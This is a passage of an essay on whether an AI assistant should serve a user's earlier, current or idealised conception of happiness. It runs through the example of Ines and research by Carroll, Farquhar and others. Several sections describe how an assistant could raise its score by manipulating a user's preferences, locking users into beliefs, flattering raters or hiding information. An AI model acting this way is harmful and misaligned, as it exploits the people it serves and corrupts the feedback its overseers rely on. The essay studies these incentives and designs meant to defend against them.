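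Dworkin argued that a patient's critical interests remain her most important interests even when she can no longer understand them, because she formed them while she was autonomous. He applied this even to Margo, a sociable woman with advancing dementia who was clearly enjoying her life. He thought that if she had signed a directive against prolonging her life with dementia, her carers should follow it.

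Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that carers should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and participate in life. She had earlier argued that a decision can affect only the present and the future, so carers have to do what is best for the patient now. She also questioned whether someone whose psychology has changed drastically is still the person who signed the directive.

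In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Agnieszka Jaworska disputed Dworkin's account of dementia, arguing that patients can still form critical interests. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may be too confused to arrange a family visit, but still believe that family ties matter. Jaworska holds that this ability to value things is enough to give the woman's present interests authority, and that her carers should help her act on them.

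None of these positions would let the earlier Ines overrule the present one. Even Dworkin gives the earlier self authority only after a person has lost the general ability to act from their own convictions, and he does not think losing the ability to make complex medical decisions is enough. Ines has lost neither ability. If a patient with full capacity changes her mind about a directive, her doctors have to follow her current decision.

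The debate also offers little help to someone who says that Ines has become a new person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who considered patients whose illness had turned them into new individuals. They concluded that if the new individual is still a person, letting the earlier one control her affairs would violate her rights.

One difference between the cases does favour the earlier conception. No one is rewarded when dementia changes a patient's outlook, but training may have rewarded the assistant for changing Ines's. That is a good reason to be suspicious of her new weights, but it depends on what caused the change and would not apply if she had reached the same weights by herself.

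### What happens when the target is fixed

Suppose developers adopt the earlier conception anyway and train an assistant to maximise it. In the notation of the previous section, the initial reward objective is:

U_IR(ξ) = R_θ₀(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ₀(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …, up to step H

As before, θ₀ is the person's original state of mind. Developers come close to this objective when they build a model of what someone wants and then train an AI to satisfy that model without updating it. Personalised assistants can be built on a similar assumption. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) criticises them for targeting currently inferred preferences without allowing for later changes in the user or society.

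People's preferences may not be settled even at the start. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Each session included 60 choices, and six pairs came up twice in every session. Among the 404 people who completed at least three sessions, spread over up to two weeks, the average person changed their answer to the same pair about 6–20% of the time. People were less consistent on pairs that involved more trade-offs.

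Some participants also relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have worked out what they really thought, and their choices alone could not show which. How people judge strangers who need kidneys is only a rough guide to how they think about their own happiness. But Ines's weights are also about trade-offs, so measuring them only once, on her first day, could make a passing answer the target for years. Measuring them several times would reduce this problem, but it would not help if her considered view later changed.

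Carroll and colleagues give the example of Charlie, who uses a therapy chatbot. At the time the chatbot learns his preferences, he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that maximises those preferences would encourage these patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

Keeping the earlier conception can lead to lock-in, which means keeping a person in the preferences they had when the AI learned them. Writers on the long-term future had used the term for the values of whole societies, and Carroll and colleagues apply it to one person's interactions with an AI. In their example, Bob is a conspiracy theorist. If the AI learns his preferences while he believes the theories, the best policy by those preferences is to keep showing them to him. If he then loses interest by chance, the best policy is to influence him until he believes them again.

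Retraining the AI on Bob's latest preferences would not necessarily free him, because as long as he is locked in, he will sincerely ask for more of the same.

An AI can also lock someone into their current preferences by keeping new experiences from them. Carroll and colleagues imagine a cooking game in which a robot helps a person make soup. The person comes to like whichever job they do, and at first they enjoy only serving the finished dishes. They could easily drop an onion into a pot while walking back across the kitchen, which would raise the team's score. But doing so would also give them a taste for working with onions, which has no value under their original preferences, so a robot trained on those preferences has a reason to block their way.

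An AI with a fixed target can still gain something by influencing people. Fixing the target removes the direct gain, because a changed person's more generous ratings no longer count. But people act on their preferences, and their actions still affect the score. If Ines discovered that she loved quiet evenings, she would start declining dinners. By her earlier weights, that would make her life worse, so the assistant could raise its score by making sure she never found out.

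A fixed target can even push people away from the values it is supposed to serve. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit's later work in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it would not make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would hate it.

Under the initial reward objective, the assistant should turn Derek into a poet and then keep encouraging him forever. This scores highly by his original ambition, but Derek now rates it at −10 per step. The −10 is only an illustration, and Carroll and colleagues point out that the gap between the two scores could be arbitrarily large.

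In another of their examples, an AI changes what someone considers good enough. A man drinks one unit of water a day and wants to drink two, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. By his original standard, he now drinks the right amount and scores 0. By his new standard, he still drinks too little and also worries about it, so he scores −5. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is implausible, but an assistant could raise a person's standards for friendship or success in a similar way.

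### Expiry dates and a right to revoke

Defenders of the earlier conception could respond by setting a time limit on it. The assistant would keep to Ines's original weights for perhaps a year, then ask her again. Most of the time it would still work from a conception it was not currently influencing, and no mistake would be permanent.

An appendix by Carroll and colleagues describes an extreme version of this proposal, in which the AI adopts the person's current preferences at every step and plans ahead as if they would never change. This AI still pushes Derek into poetry, but it stops as soon as he is unhappy there. It leaves Bob alone if he begins in his natural state, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him that way, because each new reading of his preferences confirms the last one. Ines's first renewal would have a similar weakness, because the assistant would adopt her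 new weights whether she had reached them through reflection or through its influence.

Expiry dates also work only if the AI doesn't plan past them. Suppose training adds up the scores from several years and judges each year by the conception Ines held at the start of that year. The assistant could then raise its total score by using this year to make her easier to please next year. This is in effect the real-time objective with yearly updates, and it restores the incentive that the fixed target was supposed to remove.

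The other reply is to let people revoke their earlier instructions, which fits Parfit's point that someone of sound mind can normally release us from a promise. Alice could tell her assistant in advance to refuse a sudden request for fast food but accept a cancellation that she repeats a week later. The delay would filter out most cravings and still leave her in charge of her diet.

This right to revoke must not depend on the assistant's objective. A revocation usually lowers the assistant's score under the initial reward objective, so an assistant that could prevent one would have a reason to do so. For the same reason, the assistant should not judge whether Alice's thinking is clouded. Bob does not want to use the right, so even if it is well protected, it is of little use to him.

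These replies make the view more reasonable by narrowing it. If someone made an explicit request like Alice's, the assistant would still have to honor it when that person was tempted to abandon it. In other cases, the earlier conception would apply only until the next review or clear-headed objection, and then the later one would replace it.

### The verdict on Ines

The assistant failed when judged by Ines's earlier priorities. An assistant trained on those priorities from the start would have had no reason to steer her towards such a quiet life. That is an advantage if her new priorities came mostly from the assistant she used. But an assistant trained this way would have resisted the change just as firmly if she had come to love calm through her own reflection or a friend's example.

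Using the earlier weights to decide what the assistant should do now is harder to justify. Giving Ines her old life back would be an improvement by the weights she has abandoned, but a larger loss by the weights she holds now. She is competent, she never asked the assistant to hold her to her earlier weights, and she has not asked to go back, so the assistant should not restore her old life against her wishes.

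Her earlier weights are still worth keeping on record because they are the only ones the assistant did not help form, and they show a loss that does not appear in her own reports. Developers could use them as one point of comparison when they review the assistant's actions over the year, without making them the assistant's target for the next year.

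## The case for following the conception people hold now

Ines has to live through whatever her assistant puts in her calendar next week. If it books four dinners to suit the weights she held last year, she will sit through them with the weights she holds now. According to Carroll and colleagues, the intuition behind the real-time objective is that only the current self should judge each moment, because the current self is the one experiencing it.

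Her later view may also be better informed. A year ago Ines gave calm a weight of only 0.2, but she had little experience of it, so she was partly guessing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* makes a similar point about love. Having coffee and then dinner with a new acquaintance isn't transformative, but people decades into a relationship may realise that they could never have imagined what it would be like.

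Holding people to their old views can also stop them from growing. An assistant that kept to what someone wanted at nineteen might still be promoting those things when that person is forty and wants something else. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites the philosopher L. A. Paul for the worry that anchoring people to their current values may keep them from the experiences through which values change. It also cites Richard Pettigrew, who would weigh a person's past, present and future values together.

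These arguments don't all support the same conclusion. Ines has to live through next week, which is a reason to plan it by her present weights. It isn't a reason to apply those weights to last spring, which she lived through with different ones. The argument from experience also applies to last spring, but only if she has learned something since. She may have corrected a mistake by discovering that quiet evenings are more restful than she expected, or she may have already known how restful they were and come to care more about rest. People's need to grow is a reason to leave them free to change, but it doesn't make every change an improvement.

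### "As judged by themselves"

Governments also steer people for their own good, often with nudges such as reminders and default options, which influence a choice but leave people free to choose differently. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler hold that nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". In *'Better Off, as Judged by Themselves'*, Sunstein (2017) considers whether this means their judgment before the nudge or after it, and sorts the cases into three classes.

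People often know what they want and only need help getting it. Luke has heart disease and sometimes forgets his medication, so his doctor texts him reminders. He wanted to take the medication before the texts began, and afterwards he is glad he got them. Sunstein compares this kind of help to a GPS device, which provides a route to the destination the driver has chosen.

Other people struggle with self-control. Ted wishes he had never started smoking, and finally quits because he can't bear the graphic pictures on cigarette packets. His considered wish was the same before and after he quit, so the timing of the judgment again makes no difference. Such cases seem common. In Sunstein's online survey of about 200 people, 70% agreed that they had a self-control issue and 22% disagreed.

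The remaining cases are harder because the nudge itself produces the approval. In one of Sunstein's examples, Mary's default health plan is cheap and basic, and she has no interest in switching. She would feel the same way if the default were expensive and comprehensive. In another, Jonathan liked talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings put him off, and now he can't imagine why anyone would do it.

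Ines resembles Jonathan more than Mary, because she had clear priorities before the assistant changed them. But Jonathan can point out that phoning while driving was dangerous all along, while Ines has no such fact to cite if she has only come to care more about calm.

Sunstein accepts that his test gives no way to choose between Mary's two plans, but he still finds it useful because it rules out some options. Gretchen enjoys high-calorie meals in her employer's cafeteria, then switches to salad when the employer makes it easier to reach. She likes the salad, but if she had disliked it, the redesign would have failed the test. The assistant that turned Derek into a poet would also fail, since Derek hates the result.

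People's approval of a result cannot show whether an assistant made them like it. Sunstein admits that approval may not be entirely comforting when the nudge has altered people's preferences, and he recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the defeated hero loves Big Brother. To choose between Mary's plans, he would examine her welfare directly or find out what informed people pick when they have to make an active choice, rather than rely on her own approval.

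### When the choice changes the judge

In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) extend the problem to what Paul calls transformative experiences, which can change what a person most values. They find that the test gives no definite answer in these cases, because people might be happy with their choice either way.

Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, gives the example of a one-time chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already become vampires, and they tell you it is the best thing ever. They may be sincere, but they are judging as vampires, and you have to decide as a human. Enthusiastic reviews from people who have used an AI assistant for years would have the same limitation.

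A year of declined invitations may have transformed Ines, though no single one did. Suppose another assistant had spent the same year arranging time with friends for her. At the end, she rates friendship, achievement and calm at 9, 5 and 4, and the weights she gives them have moved to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| | Quiet life (4, 5, 9) | Sociable life (9, 5, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| By her weights after the quiet year | 7.7 | 4.7 |
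| By her weights after the sociable year | 4.7 | 7.7 |

After either year, Ines rates the life she has 3 points higher than the one she would have had otherwise. So an assistant that could bring about either year cannot use her eventual approval to choose between them.

Paul and Sunstein think a direct assessment of welfare might settle such cases, although they acknowledge serious questions about whether such different lives can be compared at all. Ines's original weights would also break the tie, since the quiet life scores 5.3 under them and the sociable life 6.8, but using them would mean going back to the earlier conception.

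### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often make decisions by imagining how they will feel afterwards. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes being torn one evening between working on her paper and going to a movie. She realised she would be glad the next day if she worked, and concluded that she should. This seems like good reasoning. But a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of having a baby can also predict that she will love her child and be glad she had it, and Harman thinks it is clear that the girl should wait.

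Once she is a mother, the girl may accept that her life would have gone better if she had waited, and still reasonably prefer that her child exists. Because her gladness is not a delusion, it is harder to explain what goes wrong in her case than in Harman's example of a drug that makes people harm themselves while feeling glad they took it. Nobody would treat that deluded gladness as a reason to take the drug.

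Harman traces the mistake to a principle she calls Reflection for Desires: if you can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, and you will be no worse placed to judge then, you should have that preference now. A similar principle may be true of beliefs, because beliefs always aim at the truth. But what it is reasonable to prefer depends partly on whom you love, and that changes. The girl does not yet love her child, so she lacks the reason that will later justify her being glad.

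On this account, future gladness can indicate which choice is best, but it misleads when the choice creates an attachment that makes the gladness reasonable whether or not the choice was best.

The girl will probably also be glad if she waits, because she will love the child she has later. Harman rejects even the weaker conclusion that both choices are therefore reasonable, because the girl can see that her life will go much better if she waits.

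Another of Harman's examples is closer to Ines's case because it involves no new person to love. Someone considering joining the Army Reserves expects to become tougher and more respectful of authority, and to value those traits once they have them. Harman thinks "I'll be glad I did it" is bad reasoning here too, though she admits this is less obvious. If she is right, Ines can reasonably be glad about her quiet year even if the assistant had no good reason to give it to her.

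The assistant was also choosing for someone else. In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) examines the reasoning "you'll be glad I did it", mainly in parents' decisions about their children. She retells the story of an old circus clown whose father broke his legs as a child to make him walk comically. The clown blessed his father for it. Howard thinks the father was obviously not justified, even if he could have predicted his son's gratitude.

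Her explanation is that the father considered only the future he was about to create. Future attitudes can justify a decision only if they include those the person would have in the other relevant futures. A son with healthy legs would presumably have been glad that his father left them alone.

Howard's argument doesn't depend on ranking the possible lives. One of Harman's examples is whether to give a deaf baby a cochlear implant, and Harman assumes that it is worse to be deaf. Howard doesn't share that assumption, but she thinks "you'll be glad I did it" is a bad argument whichever way the parents decide. Similarly, one can doubt that Ines's approval justifies her quiet year without believing that quiet lives are worse than sociable ones.

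### Sour grapes

Ines may have come to care less about friendship partly because less of it is available to her. After a year of refusals, many of her friends will have stopped inviting her. If her priorities adjusted to what was still available, she has an adaptive preference. The classic example is the fox in the fable who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, the political theorist Jon Elster thinks this adjustment happens unconsciously, in response to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach.

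Elster's *Sour Grapes* raises two problems for the view that it is right to satisfy people's desires. If preferences could adapt without limit, any action would satisfy them, so we could not use the view to choose between actions. It also seems wrong to settle for satisfying an adapted preference. The fox in the fable decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour, but he would have been better off with them. An AI that aims at people's later approval faces both problems, and it may also control which options people have.

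The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum object that adaptive preferences can lead people away from things that are objectively good for them, and can hold back social progress in poor countries. A person who has learned to expect very little may be more satisfied than their circumstances warrant. Sen and Nussbaum therefore consider what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are. For Ines, their approach would require finding out whether she still has friends she could call, even if she rarely wants to.

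Adapting one's preferences to circumstances isn't always a defect. A runner whose knees give out may take up swimming and come to prefer it, and she would gain nothing by longing to run marathons. The philosopher Donald Bruckner has argued that many adaptive preferences are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal separates the good ones from the bad.

In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) rejects Ben Colburn's argument that preferences are defective if they come from covert influences. In one of the paper's cases, a woman learns what really caused her preference for ice cream and still keeps the preference. Bruckner adds that people should reflect on how they acquired a preference as well as on its content.

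For Ines, this would mean explaining how the assistant ran her calendar, then asking whether she stands by her love of calm. This is a better test than a happiness rating because it lets her object. However, the year that shaped her preference may also have shaped how she judges it. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, could read a complete history of his conversion and feel grateful for it.

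Terlazzo (2018) argues in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?* that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person from one point in time and bad from another. After an experience transforms someone, what they now prefer can be better for them than what they would have preferred after a different experience. Yet their earlier self might still have been better off with the different experience. Terlazzo argues that this is true under the most widely defended theories of well-being.

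This removes much of the apparent conflict in Ines's case. Quiet evenings can be the best thing for her now, even if a more sociable year would have been better for her as she was when she first opened the app. Critics of adaptive preferences and their opponents can both be right, because the critics are judging how the assistant should have behaved last year and their opponents how it should behave from now on.

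### Scoring everything by the last self

Developers could train an AI to serve people's later views by using what Carroll and colleagues call the final reward objective. It scores the whole history by the person's state of mind at the end, θ_H:

U_FR(ξ) = R_θH(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θH(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …, up to step H

Judging an AI by people's final view is plausible, since people often refine their views over time and may judge best in retrospect. But this objective doesn't account for how the AI influenced that view. Carroll and colleagues call it "carte blanche" for influence because it leaves out what people thought along the way.

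Under the real-time objective, influencing Bob was worthwhile only from the third step. Under the final reward objective, Bob scores even the first step from his later view as a conspiracy theorist. Influencing him in that step therefore earns 100 points, while leaving him alone earns 10, so influence is the best policy even over a single step.

Ines's case changes in the same way. The ten weeks her assistant took to change her no longer count as a loss, because her final self rates each of them 7.7 and her objections at the time don't lower the score. The total is 77 points, more than the 63 the assistant would have earned by leaving her as she was.

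According to Carroll and colleagues, the standard way of training language models on human ratings resembles this objective, because raters compare answers after reading them. A model can then earn higher ratings by flattering the raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. A few minutes of reading is unlikely to change anyone's conception of happiness, but the risk grows if developers collect the ratings after months of use.

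### Training on regret

Anderson and colleagues want to collect judgments after such delays. In the opt-in mode they propose, training would favour conversations that leave people with less regret or more clarity later on. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Hearing that the other person is probably just busy comforts the user each time, but over several weeks it can put off an honest look at the situation. The user recognises the harm only later, when they wish they had seen the situation clearly sooner.

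That is a good reason to trust a later judgment, because the user may have wanted the same kind of relationship throughout and simply learned that this wasn't one. Regret is less informative when the advice has changed the standards the user judges it by. Alice's assistant soothed her until she could eat badly without guilt, so she would report no regret. Ines doesn't regret her quiet year either. If developers trained an AI to reduce regret, they would reward it for giving good advice, but also for talking people out of the standards that would have made them regret bad advice.

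Because real outcomes take time to appear, Anderson and colleagues also suggest training a model to predict a conversation's outcome from an early part of it. This would provide feedback sooner, but the predictions would have the same problem if the model were trained on later answers from people the assistant had influenced.

Some of the other outcomes they list are harder to improve by changing what a person values. For example, the accuracy of a user's beliefs doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased with them. But progress towards goals depends on which goals developers count. If developers use the goals Ines wrote down on her first day, they return to her earlier conception of happiness, and if they use her current goals, the assistant may have helped to choose them.

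To guard against paternalism, Anderson and colleagues would let users choose whether an assistant carried out requests, thought problems through with them or challenged them. The assistant would have to justify any pushback, and users could overrule it or leave the mode they had chosen. They concede that defaults and labels could still steer people. These safeguards work well for someone who notices the assistant pulling them in a direction they don't want, but Ines is unlikely to use them because she now welcomes the direction.

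They also recommend established questionnaires for evaluation, including the PERMA Profiler and the Satisfaction with Life Scale. The PERMA Profiler measures five predefined parts of flourishing (positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment), while the Satisfaction with Life Scale lets respondents judge their lives as a whole by their own standards.

A questionnaire with a fixed list of parts would record Ines's loss of friendship even if she no longer minded it. If it gave equal weight to friendship, achievement and calm, her average would be 6 both at the start, when she rated them 7, 6 and 5, and at the end, when she rated them 4, 5 and 9. Her original weights show a loss and her present weights show a gain, but this questionnaire's average would show no change.

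So a fixed list does rely on an older conception of happiness, but that conception belonged to the questionnaire's designers and may never have been Ines's. A fixed list makes it harder for an AI to raise its score by changing her priorities. But if she came to value something missing from the list, helping her with it would not raise the AI's score. The Satisfaction with Life Scale avoids that problem by letting her answer from her current conception, which the AI may have shaped. On either questionnaire, she might also use the numbers differently after a year.

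### Keeping the user model up to date

*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, makes the case for following people's current values more quickly. It presents a mathematical model in which each user's values are a point in space, and the environment has an ideal point that moves over time. Users do better when they are closer to the ideal. Each user has an AI assistant that estimates their values and updates the estimate at every step:

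M(t+1) = (1 − λ)M(t) + λV(t)

Here V is the user's values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, λ is how quickly the assistant learns, and α is how strongly it pulls the user towards its estimate. Since the estimate is always somewhat out of date, the assistant pulls users back towards their past values.

In the researchers' model, a single user in a steadily changing environment lags behind the ideal by (α + λ) / (λw) steps of change, where w is how quickly the user learns from the environment. With the default values of 0.1 for α, 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w, the user is 40 steps behind, compared with 20 without any pull from the assistant. Raising λ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24 steps, so faster updating removes most of the extra lag caused by the assistant.

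They also simulated sudden changes in the environment and measured how long people took to regain 90% of their previous well-being (the paper's "utility"). Recovery was much slower when α was above 0.25 and λ was below 0.1. After one extreme shock, users whose assistants pulled on them weakly recovered quickly, while those whose assistants pulled strongly remained badly adapted but kept using their assistants.

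This is a good argument against leaving an assistant with an outdated picture of its user. But in this model, an assistant can only pull people towards values they have held before. It gets no reward for moving them towards more convenient values, so the simulations can't show what happens when an assistant has that incentive and updates rapidly. If Ines's assistant nudged her towards calm and updated its estimate every evening, it would record each small shift it caused as her new preference.

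The model does include a related danger, which the paper calls a trust trap. People use an assistant more when its estimate of their values is close to those values, even if both have drifted from what the environment requires. Sycophancy makes this worse by hiding mismatches. Under the paper's formula and default settings, a gap of 0.5 between a user's values and the assistant's estimate reduces the probability of use to 29%. If sycophancy hides 80% of that gap, the probability is 78%.

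In the simulation, the researchers can detect a trust trap because they set the ideal values themselves, but there is no agreed ideal for Ines's happiness. If her assistant's picture of her matches her own perfectly, the picture is up to date, though the assistant could still have changed her to fit it.

### What Ines's approval can settle

Ines's current priorities should guide what the assistant does tomorrow. She has to live with the results, and she knows more about quiet evenings than she did a year ago. The assistant should keep its picture of her up to date, and if she asks for fewer dinners, it should book fewer.

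Her approval is much weaker evidence that the past year was a success, because she might have approved just as strongly of a sociable year. Her opinion would count for more if she could point to something she had learned, such as that she had been exhausted for years without realising it, and for less if she had stopped wanting friends because they had stopped calling.

Ines's later reports of happiness should count for least in training. An assistant can follow her current wishes without being rewarded for how happy she later says she is. If developers add that reward, the assistant can earn it by changing what she means by happiness, and the more completely it succeeds, the less reason she will have to complain.

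## The case for the conception people would hold without the AI, or on reflection

Ines's earlier weights may be out of date, and the assistant helped form her later ones. Another option is to judge the year by weights she may never hold, such as those she would have reached without the assistant or those she would settle on if she knew more and thought carefully.

### The person she would have become

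Carroll and colleagues call one version of the first idea the natural shifts objective. It starts from a forecast of the person's state of mind at each step if the AI did nothing, and uses that forecast to score whatever the AI really does. Since nobody can be sure how a person would have changed, the objective averages over the possibilities:

U_NS(ξ) = Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)

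The score for step t is the average of the scores the person would give that step in each state of mind they might have been in at that point without the AI, weighted by the probability of each state.

Suppose that without the assistant, Ines would either have kept her earlier weights or have reached her later ones by herself. Her two lives then score as follows:

| Chance of reaching her later weights alone | Life at the start | Life after a year |
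|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.3 | 5.3 |
| 20% | 6.1 | 5.8 |
| 40% | 5.9 | 6.3 |
| 100% | 5.4 | 7.7 |

The two lives are level at a chance of about 30%. Below that, the year made her worse off, and above it, better off.

The assistant can't raise its score by changing this chance, because it describes a year in which the assistant did nothing. The objective also avoids some of the lock-in that a fixed target can cause. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, he would lose interest after one step without the AI, so his present view counts only for the first step. The best policy is to show him the theories once and leave him alone after that.

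An AI with this objective can still benefit from influencing people as a means to something else. Derek would have gone on wanting to be a poet if nobody had encouraged him, so the AI would still turn him into a poet, even though he hates being one.

Carroll and colleagues also consider a constrained real-time objective, which rules out influence altogether. It scores each step by the person's actual state of mind, but allows only policies that satisfy this condition:

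P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

The assistant may do anything for Ines that keeps the probability of each way her state of mind could develop the same as it would be without the assistant. It could probably renew her library books. But θ covers beliefs and emotions as well as priorities, so on a strict reading the assistant could not cheer her up after a bad day or tell her about a concert she would otherwise have missed. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examined, the only optimal policy under this objective was to do nothing.

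### Removing the reward for changing her

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a less strict method, which allows an AI to change people but removes its incentive to do so. The method applies to "delicate state", meaning a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. Ines's priorities are probably delicate in both respects, since nobody can write down the correct ones and someone who tried to change them might well succeed.

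An assistant can affect Ines's rating of her week by two causal paths. It can change her calendar, or it can change her priorities so that she rates the same calendar differently. A path-specific objective counts only the first path. It works like this:

1. Designers divide the world into a delicate part, such as Ines's priorities, and the rest, such as her calendar.
2. They forecast how her priorities would develop under some default behaviour.
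3. For each action open to the assistant, they work out what would happen to her calendar and score the result as if her priorities had followed the forecast.
4. The assistant takes the action with the best score. At the next decision, the calculation starts again from Ines as she is by then.

The most principled way to forecast is to simulate a default policy that the designers trust. If they can't, they can use a rule for how such priorities usually develop, or assume that her priorities won't change. Whichever method they choose, the forecast must not depend on the assistant's action, or the second path would reopen.

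Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way would earn 10, but a person is blocking it, standing beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the water and takes the short way. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates as if the person will stay on the path whatever it does, so it gains nothing by pushing them and goes the long way. If the person falls into the river by accident, though, this agent takes the short way.

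An assistant trained like this would have no incentive to steer Ines towards calm, because its calculation would exclude the later weeks she would rate at 7.7. If she came to love calm anyway, it would plan her next week around calm. This is an advantage over the natural shifts objective, which would keep scoring her weeks by a forecast from the day she started.

Starting again from the person's present state also has a drawback, because it can keep Bob a conspiracy theorist, just as an AI that adopts his latest preferences at every step would. Under the natural shifts objective, the AI would have shown him one more theory and then stopped.

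The method also makes an AI safe only if the delicate part of the world is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a stable but manipulable system to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but stays shut if you press it at random.

They tested their method on the simulated news site that Krueger and colleagues had built. They treated users' interests as delicate, but their loyalty to the site as something the system could fairly try to earn. All three kinds of forecast slowed the drift in users' interests without meaningfully reducing accuracy. But the interests still drifted, even under completely random recommendations, because the simulated users became more interested in whatever they saw.

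Ines's priorities could be unstable in the same way. An assistant with no incentive to change them might still do so as a side effect of keeping her evenings free, and a path-specific objective does nothing to prevent that.

### Problems with the baseline

All of these proposals must say what would have happened without the AI, which becomes harder as more people use one. If Ines had not used this assistant, she might have used a rival that made her just as fond of calm. Or she might have used none, while her friends' assistants declined her invitations. Or nobody might have had an assistant, but that would tell us little about her prospects in this world. Each comparison gives a different forecast, and "without the AI" could mean any of them.

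A developer could ask randomly chosen people to go without an assistant for a year and see how their priorities changed. The results would be useful evidence, but those people would still live among people who use assistants. The experiment would also measure average effects, while the verdict on Ines depends on what would have happened to her without the assistant. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects over more than one step, so designers also need assumptions of the kind a simulator can supply.

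Carroll and colleagues still find the baseline useful for theoretical analysis, and say that designers should be especially cautious about influence where the baseline is unclear. That advice is sensible, but it isn't enough to determine which forecast to use for Ines.

Even a perfect forecast of how someone would change without the AI might be a poor standard, because people can change for the worse on their own. Suppose that without the assistant, Ines would have met a controlling partner and given up her friends to please him. The natural shifts objective would then evaluate her year by the priorities he would have talked her into.

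The baseline can also exclude help that people value. Left alone, Diana would go on wanting her AI trainer to leave her on the couch. The natural shifts objective therefore penalizes the trainer for nudging her, and the constrained objective forbids it. Carroll and colleagues observe that beneficial influence may be the main reason to build some systems, such as educational assistants and therapy chatbots. A standard based on what people would want without the AI has little to offer for these systems, because people come to them for help.

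### What a better-informed Ines would want

An alternative is to judge by an improved version of the person. Carroll and colleagues call this a privileged reward objective. It picks one state of mind, θ*, as the correct judge and scores every step by it:

U_PR(ξ) = R_θ*(s₀, a₀, s₁) + R_θ*(s₁, a₁, s₂) + …, up to step H

The difficulty is choosing θ*. Philosophers have proposed full-information accounts, under which what is good for a person depends on what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts.

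In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a process he called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly and vividly considers the available relevant information, without pressure from authority, reward or loaded language. He counted the desires that survive this process as rational. For example, if Ines's love of calm depended on a mistaken belief that her friends found her tiresome, it might fade once she had taken in the truth.

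Peter Railton, in *Moral Realism* (1986), distinguished what an informed person wants for themselves from what they would want their uninformed self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not realising that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want his actual self to want clear fluids instead. The distinction is necessary because the informed and uninformed selves have different needs. A fully informed Ines would have no use for a restaurant guide, but she would want the real Ines to have one.

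These accounts work well for Lonnie because he already wants to feel better and only needs to know how. Ines is asking which kind of life is better for her, and it is less clear what information would answer that question.

David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the ideal judge would have to know what each life is like from the inside to compare lives properly, but that some lives can't be combined in one person's experience. For an Amish person who knows little of other ways of life, that ignorance is part of what life is like, and a judge who has lived many other lives can't experience it. Sobel considered letting the judge live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end. He doubted that someone who suddenly had all those memories would judge reliably.

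Connie Rosati objected in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that how people respond to information depends on their character. Someone who could fully appreciate every life open to Ines would need abilities and traits that Ines lacks. That person might be so unlike Ines that Ines would have no reason to accept their verdict.

Both objections are strongest when the idealisation is extreme. Ines doesn't need to experience every possible life to learn how many friends have stopped calling, and she would still be recognisably herself afterwards. But a modest amount of information may leave the question open. After either the quiet year or the sociable year described earlier, she could know the same facts and still prefer the life she had.

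An AI would also have to predict what the ideal Ines wants, and nobody could check the prediction against her. Choosing θ* correctly does not remove every incentive for influence either. Carroll and colleagues point out that maximising one privileged reward function can push a person away from it, as happened to Derek when the AI served his ambition to be a poet.

### Authentic happiness

L. W. Sumner's theory in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) relies on a much less idealised judge. He understands happiness as a person's satisfaction with their life, which includes how the life feels to them and how they judge it. That satisfaction amounts to well-being only if it is authentic, meaning informed and autonomous.

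One of Sumner's examples is a woman who has relied for years on the devotion of a partner who was unfaithful and self-serving all along. She can truthfully say she was happy, but when she learns about the deception, she may conclude that those years did not go well for her. On Sumner's view, she decides how much the truth matters, so information counts only if it would change her own assessment.

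Ines's satisfaction is her best evidence of how well her life is going until there is reason to doubt it. If she were still satisfied after learning how the assistant ran her calendar, her happiness would pass the test of information. It is harder to tell whether her happiness is autonomous, because that depends on how she came by her priorities as well as on what she thinks of them now.

This makes authentic happiness a better guide than full information for reviewing an assistant, since it starts with answers a real person can give. It is still a risky training target, because an assistant rewarded for satisfaction that survives disclosure could learn to make people's satisfaction resistant to disclosure.

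### Coherent extrapolated volition

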